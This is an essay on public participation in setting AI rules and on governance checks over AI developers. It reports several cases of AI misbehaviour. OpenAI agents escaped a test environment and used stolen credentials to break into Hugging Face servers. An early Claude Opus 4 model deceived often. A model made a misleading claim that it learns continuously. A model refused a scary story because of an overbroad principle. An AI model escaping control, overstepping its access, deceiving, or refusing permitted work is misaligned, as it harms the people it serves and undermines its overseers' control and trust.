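For a question that splits people evenly, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size. For a sample of 1,000 people, that is about 3 percentage points either way. If 2% of adults are in treatment for a drug problem, the sample will contain about 20 of them, and the margin for that group will be about 22 points. If 12 of the 20 want the chatbot to discuss safer doses, real support among people in treatment could be anywhere from about 38% to 82%. The company would have a precise figure for the public but wouldn't know whether most people in treatment, who have the most at stake, want the chatbot to do this.

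To estimate the views of people in treatment to within 5 points, the company would need about 384 of them, which would take a general sample of about 19,000. Recruiting them separately through clinics would work much better. An organiser usually wants to hear a small group's reasons anyway, and can learn those from 20 long conversations.

The organiser should publish how it recruited participants, whichever method it uses, and how many people refused. Kim and colleagues found that participatory AI projects often fail to document their recruitment.

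### Informing people and collecting their views

People who know little about chatbots can't easily judge how one should behave, so Meta, which owns Facebook, teaches the participants in its community forums. According to Meta, participants start with educational materials and then discuss the topic in groups of 8 to 10 on an online platform with an AI moderator. A panel of industry experts answers their questions. Participants complete surveys before and after, so the organisers can see which opinions changed.

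The change may reflect what people think once they know more, or a slant in the materials. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps to write the materials, which gives some protection against slant. A panel that included critics of the industry would also help. For a forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) also compared participants with a control group, which helps to separate the effect of taking part from the effect of that month's news.

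Polis, an open-source web tool, is much cheaper to run. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, shown one at a time (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). A national consultation in Taiwan used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Unlike a fixed survey, Polis lets participants raise points the organiser never thought of. But they don't argue about each other's statements, so it mostly collects opinions people already held.

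### Combining thousands of votes

An organiser could rank statements by total support, but then a large group could outvote a small one on everything. Polis uses a different measure, the group-aware consensus score. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and splits the map into between two and five opinion groups. For each statement, it estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates. Small and colleagues' formula amounts to this:

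- Estimate for one group = (agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)
- Score for the statement = the estimates for all the groups, multiplied together

The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and they make little difference once many people have. In this example, 100 people vote on two rules about illegal drugs:

| Statement | Group A (80 people) | Group B (20 people) | Overall support | Score |
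|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should refuse all questions about illegal drugs | 76 agree | 1 agrees | 77% | 0.939 × 0.091 = 0.085 |
| The AI should explain the risks when it answers questions about illegal drugs | 56 agree | 14 agree | 70% | 0.695 × 0.682 = 0.474 |

The refusal rule has more support overall, but its score is far lower because nearly everyone in group B rejects it. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low. This protects minorities whether or not their views are reasonable. For example, a group of people who think the moon landings were faked could block a rule that the AI should state the scientific consensus.

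Each extra group lowers the score. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so organisers can't carry a cut-off from one consultation to another. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score can also rise when most of the larger group does not approve of a statement. Suppose 70 people are in one group and 30 in the other, and 60 of the 100 approve. If 60% of each group approves, the product is 0.36. If the approvers are the whole smaller group and only 43% of the larger one, the product is 0.43. Another platform, Remesh, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so it would score the even split higher.

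Blair and colleagues object mainly that Polis and Remesh each divide people into groups in only one way. Deaf participants, for example, might be spread across both Polis groups because they disagree about politics. If they all reject a rule on voice-only replies, neither group's approval rate falls by much, and the score gives them little protection. To score a statement, Blair and colleagues would split participants by their votes on each of the other statements, measure how much the statement appeals to both sides, and average the results. In their tests, this was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's method. It still depends on someone having submitted a statement that divides people along the relevant line, so it can supplement separate recruitment of small groups but not replace it.

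### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write a constitution for an AI model. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe the project produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and aimed to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They didn't match for race because the company's tools couldn't track it. They accepted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The filter probably improved the answers, but it excluded people who had paid no attention to AI, even though AI might still change their lives.

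The organisers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. A typical participant voted on roughly one in seven of these, and each statement received at most about 140 votes on average. The score for a single statement was therefore much less certain than if all 1,002 participants had voted on it.

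Polis found two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was therefore 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group. The rule about explaining drug risks would have scored well below that. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

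They then trained a model by a method called Constitutional AI. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and learns from the rewritten versions. Next, it compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in the final stage of training. Huang and colleagues trained a second model on Anthropic's constitution and kept everything else the same.

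The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Only Anthropic's version included a warning against giving medical, legal or financial advice.

The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found no clear difference in how helpful they were. The paper reports a small difference in harmlessness but describes it inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

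The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the change of text probably caused the reduction in bias. This is weaker evidence for involving the public, because Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability themselves, although only the public had done so. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude's constitution.

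Some principles worked badly. One of the public's principles favoured the "least scary" response, and the model declined when someone asked it for a very scary story about death. Few of the people who voted for that principle were probably thinking of scary stories. Another principle favoured responses that show learning from mistakes. When someone asked the model whether it could learn new things, it misleadingly answered that it was designed to learn continuously, even though the same constitution repeatedly required honesty. Participants had voted on each principle separately, and the model had to handle conflicts between them.

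Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how well such a model follows specific principles. An organiser who repeats the exercise should therefore write test prompts for each principle and show participants the results before the model launches.

### OpenAI's grants and collective alignment

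In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

OpenAI published a fuller exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 in each of the other countries. Even if these samples had been random, each would typically have had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Participants also had to read English, so in many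 countries the sample probably leaned towards people with more education.

OpenAI then asked a reasoning model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds, because it depends on how one AI model interprets a document that OpenAI admits is "inherently underspecified". The model may also have agreed with people partly because it had learned from human preferences in its earlier training.

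To turn disagreements into changes, OpenAI had a reasoning model and a researcher each propose amendments. The researcher noticed points that the model missed, such as how participants wanted a chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on the AI news site LLMBase, the update revised guidelines on political content.

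The reasons OpenAI gave for caution mostly concern political persuasion and sexual content. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt might reasonably see no harm in a persuasive political message, but allowing such messages across millions of conversations could enable mass manipulation. Participants who approved of erotica had not had to weigh it against children's safety. These are good reasons not to copy the rankings straight into policy, but they also show faults in what OpenAI asked. It could have told the same participants about the wider risks and let them reconsider. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them, but it published the data, so outsiders can look for patterns it missed.

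### Meta's community forums

Meta has run the longest series of public consultations of this kind. Its first two forums were about social media and virtual reality, and it turned to AI in 2023.

| Date | Topic | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | 5 | 257 |
| 2022 | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality | 32 | Nearly 6,500 |
| October 2023 | Principles for generative AI | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
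| October 2024 | How AI agents should interact with users | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | How people should use AI agents | India, United States | 503 |

Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta for the 2025 forum on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk work, but cautious about complex medical and financial tasks. They accepted more autonomy if the user had to give final approval. Participants in both countries also liked agents that adapt to their culture, but wanted to tell agents their preferences instead of having agents guess from their location or language.

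These answers are more specific than "be helpful" or "be fair", so a designer could act on them. They also show why it is useful to run one forum for several companies. If six firms hear the same public demand for final approval at the same time, each has less reason to fear that its rivals will ignore the demand, although the firms would still need to agree to act on it.

It is harder to find out what changed as a result. Meta says the forum on virtual reality played a direct role in its decision to offer mute assist, which automatically detects speech, to creators in public virtual worlds. It promises to publish updates on how each forum has affected its decisions. Companies often change products for several reasons, so outsiders can't check a claim like Meta's without a dated record of its earlier plans.

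### Whether the results bind anyone

None of these exercises appears to bind the company that ran it. Meta uses forum results to "inform" its products and policies, and OpenAI's proposals had to pass internal review, so both count as consultation on the ladder of participation.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a few outside experts, but not from the tens of millions of people who use Claude. Anthropic had shown in 2023 that it could train a model on the public's principles, so the lack of public input was a choice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* announced that the project's Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys,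 would become permanent in 2026. It also reports that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the findings, for example to decide what to test for.

From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on some policy changes, and the result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, almost 90% of voters opposed the changes, which included a proposal to end such votes. But only about 670,000 of roughly a billion users voted, so Facebook went ahead. A binding vote can give users very little power if the company sets a turnout threshold that they can't realistically reach.

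Binding a company to every result would also be unwise. Huang and colleagues' participants gave high scores to the principle that ruled out scary stories, and no company should have to launch a model with a fault like that. It would be more workable for the company to publish a cut-off beforehand and promise to adopt each proposal that passes it or explain publicly why not. If the company refuses a proposal, it should return it to the participants, who could withdraw, amend or repeat it. If they repeat it, someone outside the product team should decide whether to adopt it. This would give the public more than consultation and still let the company correct a bad rule.

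### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that the company still chooses the questions. In 2024 Meta asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. OpenAI chose all of its prompts. In Collective Constitutional AI, moderators removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not report anything. AI agents can now send emails and fill in forms, so the rule would matter a great deal today.

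Huang and colleagues reply that their starting statements probably had little influence, since participants added so many others. This is a fair answer about the wording of rules, but not about questions outside the exercise. Participants were asked to help pick rules for a chatbot, so someone who wanted no chatbot had nowhere to say so. A company could let an independent body set the agenda, with some time reserved for questions that participants raise.

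Sampling the public of a single country is a problem when the product is used worldwide. Anthropic's constitution had four principles on avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer societies. Collective Constitutional AI included respect for non-Western perspectives among its starting statements, but the final text produced by its American participants has no such principle. This could happen without hostility, because people tend to think of protections they might need themselves.

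The usual answer is to recruit in more countries, as Meta and OpenAI have done. The samples in each country are then small, and somebody has to decide whether an Indian and a Dutch participant count equally or in proportion to their countries' populations. Landemore suggests publishing results by region, so that an average does not hide the differences. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several default settings that reflect different value systems. This would suit matters such as politeness or humour, but it would be dangerous where a local majority wants the model to help persecute a minority, so basic rights need to apply everywhere.

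*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective constitution is a kind of majority rule, even within a single country. The consensus score partly addresses this, since a statement with 77% support is still excluded if an opinion group firmly opposes it. But the same rule removes most of the difficult questions. Collective Constitutional AI left out a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two opinion groups disagreed on them. The model must still respond when a user's freedom conflicts with other people's welfare, so the company decides by default how it should. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared.

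As a result, the public has had the most influence over rules that few people oppose. Companies could let each user decide some contested matters, which is what participants in the forum on agents wanted for cultural preferences. That will not work when one person's choice affects others. People then need a longer process in which they hear each other's reasons and look for a compromise. If they still disagree, the company should publish the disagreement along with its own decision, so that nobody mistakes the company's view for the public's.

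The most basic limitation is that people can influence how a model talks without having any say over whether a company builds it, how powerful it is or who may buy it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that their method could distract from decisions about how AI companies are run. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* gives the example of US Central Command, which by multiple accounts was still using Claude to help identify targets during strikes on Iran in March 2026, despite a government-wide ban on the model. The paper argues that whether AI should identify bombing targets is "a question for legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics", however firmly one company resists.

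When OpenAI offered its grants in 2023, it called them "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes*. Landemore wants the companies to ask the public much larger questions, including what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it, because only the companies can reach a billion people within weeks. She concedes that the answers would come from an unrepresentative part of humanity, but notes that men wrote the early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected them. Women won that correction by gaining the vote, which gave them power over lawmakers. Neither users nor affected non-users have such power over an AI company.

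## Boards, employees and outside evaluators as checks on AI companies

Frontier AI developers decide what to train, test and release all year round, but they consult the public only occasionally. At Anthropic and OpenAI, parties other than ordinary shareholders can question these decisions as they come up. A trust appoints most of Anthropic's directors, and a non-profit foundation with a safety committee controls OpenAI. Employees at both companies may also object, and both companies let some outside evaluators test their models.

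| Party | Who appoints it | What it may see | What it may stop | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Notice of major changes to the company; other terms are unpublished | Reportedly, important decisions, though on undisclosed terms; it can also replace most directors | Fellow trustees, by not re-electing a member; apparently also a supermajority of stockholders |
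| OpenAI Foundation board | Its own directors | The company's affairs, largely through directors who sit on both boards | Any decision, by replacing the company's directors | Its own directors; state attorneys general can go to court |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Safety procedures and test results | The release of a model | The foundation's board |
| Employees | The company | Whatever their work gives them access to | Nothing formally, apart from a few votes at Anthropic | The company |
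| Outside evaluators | Usually the company, by invitation | What their agreement allows | Nothing | The company, by not inviting them again |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets directors put safety before profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue to enforce it, so a translator who loses work to AI cannot. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

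Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 to help keep the company to its purpose. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the Trust holds a share with no financial value that lets it appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by the pseudonymous blogger loops. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) emphasised that trustees own no shares in the company.

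In late October, the other trustees were a Harvard physicist and experts in global health and national security, and one seat was vacant, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). No group that AI might harm chose any of these trustees, though they may well be good judges of humanity's interests.

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the offering and a concurrent private sale raised about $117 billion after costs. The Trust kept its power over four board seats. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a planned new share for the seven co-founders that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. New investors therefore can't outvote the founders or replace the Trust's directors. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster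 profits, but it also strengthens the managers whom the Trust is supposed to check, since the chief executive and the president are both co-founders.

The Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It can block important decisions, but under terms Anthropic has not disclosed, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). It is also unclear who would have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board.

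Managers also have some influence over whom the Trust appoints. For one of the Trust's four board seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse an appointment, or a removal made without alleging misconduct, and put the question to a vote of employees, as 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on this committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust's majority is also narrow. In late October one of its seats was empty, so its appointees held only three of the six filled seats. Before the share sale, the company's charter let the chief executive break a tie, according to loops.

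Stockholders may be able to overrule the Trust altogether. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the Trust's lawyers, describes a safeguard for a supermajority of stockholders, with a threshold that rises over time. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how the founders' new votes affect this safeguard. If those votes count, everyone else together has only 49.9% of the vote and could not abolish the Trust without the founders. The founders could then protect the Trust from investors for as long as they supported it.

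Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put more pressure on this structure. Suppliers can apply some of that pressure even without votes. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of shares and may provide another $10 billion in financing if certain conditions are met. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, sensibly suggests that investors ask whether the power to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

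### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later built a business under it. To restructure that business, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. OpenAI first planned to end the non-profit's control, but decided in May 2025 to keep it after discussions with both offices. That October the business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

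The attorneys general attached conditions. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority over safety procedures. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The conditions also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions.

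The committee's power is clearer than the Trust's because the agreement names the decision that the committee can stop. The chief executive or a designee normally makes that decision, judging whether each model is safe enough to release after an internal group assesses its risks. The committee can stop the decision only if it learns of a problem in time and chooses to step in.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are partial exceptions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, observes the company's board without a vote. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the foundation itself has a financial conflict, because its 26%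 stake is worth more when the company does well.

OpenAI accepted these conditions because it had started as a charity, so they do not constrain a developer that started as an ordinary company. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board.

### Staff dissent and whistleblower law

Employees often learn of a problem before directors do. They can argue internally, refuse a task, resign, or report the company to the authorities. Many own shares, so they can lose money when a release is delayed. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports.

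California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing some of these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

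The Act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer who notices a danger in another team's work must rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and a company can build something dangerous without breaking any law. European Union rules are broader in some ways. Since August 2026 they have protected people, including contractors, who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, and they allow someone to go public if the authorities fail to respond in time.

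Anthropic's share sale gave its staff another way to report concerns, because US securities law protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors. This would cover reports of a false statement about safety in a prospectus, but not reports that the company released a model after honestly disclosing that it was dangerous.

### Evaluators with access before release

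Outside evaluators include government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and private groups, such as the non-profit METR. They test whether a model can do dangerous things or resist control. A short trial of the public chatbot reveals little about either, so evaluators may also need access to a version without safety filters, the model's written reasoning, and details of its training.

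Developers decide how much time and information outside evaluators get. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. By April 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test some models. Greater access can also limit an evaluator's freedom to publish. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 in summer 2025 and received some sensitive internal information, but in return OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report before publication.

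An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the company to invite it back. The audits promised in the White House Accord of September 2026 could reduce that dependence if the companies do not choose their own auditors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI said that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives each side's account.

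OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information they had mishandled.

Korbak said the company objected to the way Korbak had communicated with METR but gave no further details. Korbak also said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. The researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

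Much of both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what they thought their job required. A company needs such rules to protect valuable secrets, and some secrets, such as a way around a model's safeguards, are also dangerous if leaked. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, and outsiders have too little information to judge whether the penalty was fair.

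The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right. Evaluators rely on staff to tell them about things nobody has written down, such as an odd result that a team never followed up. After three colleagues lose their jobs, other employees may check every message with a lawyer or avoid the evaluator altogether. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups after their dismissal, the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their case had already discouraged open disagreement.

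California's Act would probably not protect an employee for talking to METR, because private evaluators aren't on its list of recipients to whom employees may report. A written agreement could fill this gap by naming several employees who may speak to the evaluator, defining what they may share, and letting the evaluator contact the board's safety committee directly. If managers wanted to discipline one of those employees for speaking to the evaluator, the committee would review the case first. OpenAI could still protect its secrets under this agreement.

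### Staff who doubt that models can be released safely

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026), Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

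"Many" doesn't specify what proportion of employees are worried, and those who are may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But these employees are among the few people who have seen how the models behave, and neither company's response gives much reason to dismiss their concern. None of them can vote on whether to release a model. Anthropic's special class of employee shares, for example, carries votes only on certain limited matters.

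Staff have also debated keeping the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic told Axios that this does not make a model safe. It would also bypass several of the checks on AI companies. An evaluator whose agreement begins shortly before a release might never see the model. OpenAI's committee can require changes to safety procedures, but its clearest power, halting a release, would not apply. The model could still write the company's code, or escape from a test environment as OpenAI's agents did in July.

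### Has any of these checks changed a costly decision?

There is no documented case in which Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stopped or delayed a release that management wanted. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained earlier that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Companies do sometimes hold back a product. Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in 2022 and did not release it until 2023, but its leaders made that choice before the Trust existed.

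The Trust may have changed minds in private, but people outside the company can't rely on influence they have no way to see. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust. Future editions could list the decisions the trustees questioned and what happened next, with confidential details removed.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that a body like the Trust can also do too much. They describe its members as self-appointing guardians who can override investors for the sake of a mission. The only earlier example they know of is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect the company's social mission, and for two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. In 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they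 would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. This harmed investors, and Unilever then gave the Israeli seller what it needed to keep selling there permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as another such failure. After the board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, most of the directors who had removed him left. Several safety-minded researchers later moved to companies that could compete with OpenAI. Two cases are limited evidence, and OpenAI is a doubtful test of a safety veto because an independent review found that the board dismissed Altman over a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Still, both boards had formal authority but lost to people whose cooperation they needed to use it. Unilever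 ran Ben & Jerry's operations and finances, and OpenAI's board could not run the company without its staff.

Parties with their own leverage have been more effective checks. The attorneys general could obstruct OpenAI's restructuring, and the non-profit kept control. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

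The closest case among evaluators involves Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version that May. The company received the advice early enough to act on it, but there is no public sign that the advice delayed the launch or cost Anthropic any sales.

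Even a guardian who stops a dangerous release may protect few people. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two companies have guardians, the others will rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies give up.

### A checklist for judging independence

These questions apply to a trust, a board committee or an outside evaluator. The answers should come from documents that the company can't change on its own.

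1. Who chose the members? Look for at least one whom an affected group or a public authority picked.
2. Who can remove them, and for what reasons? If managers can do it without giving a reason, the body is not independent of them.
3. Does anyone on it, or the body itself, gain money when the company releases a product? Count shares, fees, donations and the hope of future work.
4. Can it see raw test results and talk to staff without an executive's permission? Check what happened to the last employee who spoke to it.
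5. Which decisions can it stop? The power should name them, and should cover models that the company uses only internally.
6. What happens if it is undecided or still waiting for information? A release should wait for its approval, not go ahead until it objects.
7. Can it publish a disagreement without the company's approval? A short delay to remove dangerous details is reasonable.
8. Are its rules public, including any way for shareholders to override it?
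9. Has it ever changed a decision at a cost to the company? If nobody can name an occasion, treat its protection as unproven, however distinguished its members are.

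## Getting rival AI developers to cooperate on safety

A safety committee can halt only its own company's release, so the public also needs rival developers to be careful. Rivals cooperate on safety when each keeps to a testing standard because it expects the others to. They can still compete on price and quality. Askell and colleagues analysed when companies have reason to cooperate this way, and why the usual business pressures may not make AI developers careful enough.

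### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

Most companies make their products reasonably safe because customers might leave, victims might sue, or a regulator might step in. AI developers face the same pressures, but Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI.

Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can't tell from the outside how often it will fail, and even the model's developer may struggle to explain a particular answer. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor method if the first accident is a catastrophe. Developers may also misjudge their own products, and a company that wrongly believes its model is safe will spend too little on testing.

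Lawsuits work best when a victim can trace an injury to one company. If AI-generated text makes everyone trust what they read online a little less, nobody can say which developer owes money to whom. Lawsuits also deter very large harms too weakly, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend only about a tenth of what prevention is worth.

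Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. When Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019, few laws dealt specifically with AI. The European Union and California have since passed some, which weakens this part of their argument, although developers still move much faster than legislators.

Drug companies also gain a great deal from being first, yet they don't usually race each other to sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers together have made unsafe drugs too costly to sell. A drug company doesn't need to trust its rivals to run trials, because the regulator won't let any company sell a drug until it has run them. Where nobody does this for AI developers, they have to rely on trust.

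### When being careful pays

Suppose two companies are finishing powerful models, and each must decide whether to test its model carefully or rush it out. This table shows the payoff to one company, on a scale that covers money, reputation and anything else it cares about. Its rival faces the same numbers. The reasoning comes from Askell and colleagues, who use letters instead of numbers.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
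|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company rushes** | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance, in the company's view, that its rival will be careful. The expected payoffs are:

- Being careful: 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Rushing: 3 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Being careful has a higher expected value than rushing only if *p* is above one half. At 60%, being careful is worth 2.4 and rushing 2.2. At 40%, being careful is worth 1.6 and rushing 1.8. Both companies prefer that both be careful, and neither gains by rushing when its rival is careful, but both will still rush if each expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each chase a hare if they expect the other to.

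Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which is *p*, and each of the other four corresponds to a number in the table. A fairly small improvement in any of these four numbers lowers the level of trust needed from one half to one third.

| Factor | What changes | Care pays if *p* is above | A measure that could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | 1/2, as before | Outside auditors confirm that each company ran its tests |
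| Shared upside | 4 becomes 5 | 1/3 | Companies share safety research, so careful testing costs less and works better |
| Low exposure | 0 becomes 0.5 | 1/3 | Governments and other large customers reserve some contracts for tested models |
| Low advantage | 3 becomes 2 | 1/3 | Customers can switch supplier easily, so an early launch does not lock them in |
| Shared downside | 1 becomes 0.5 | 1/3 | After a serious accident, every company that skipped the tests has to suspend sales |

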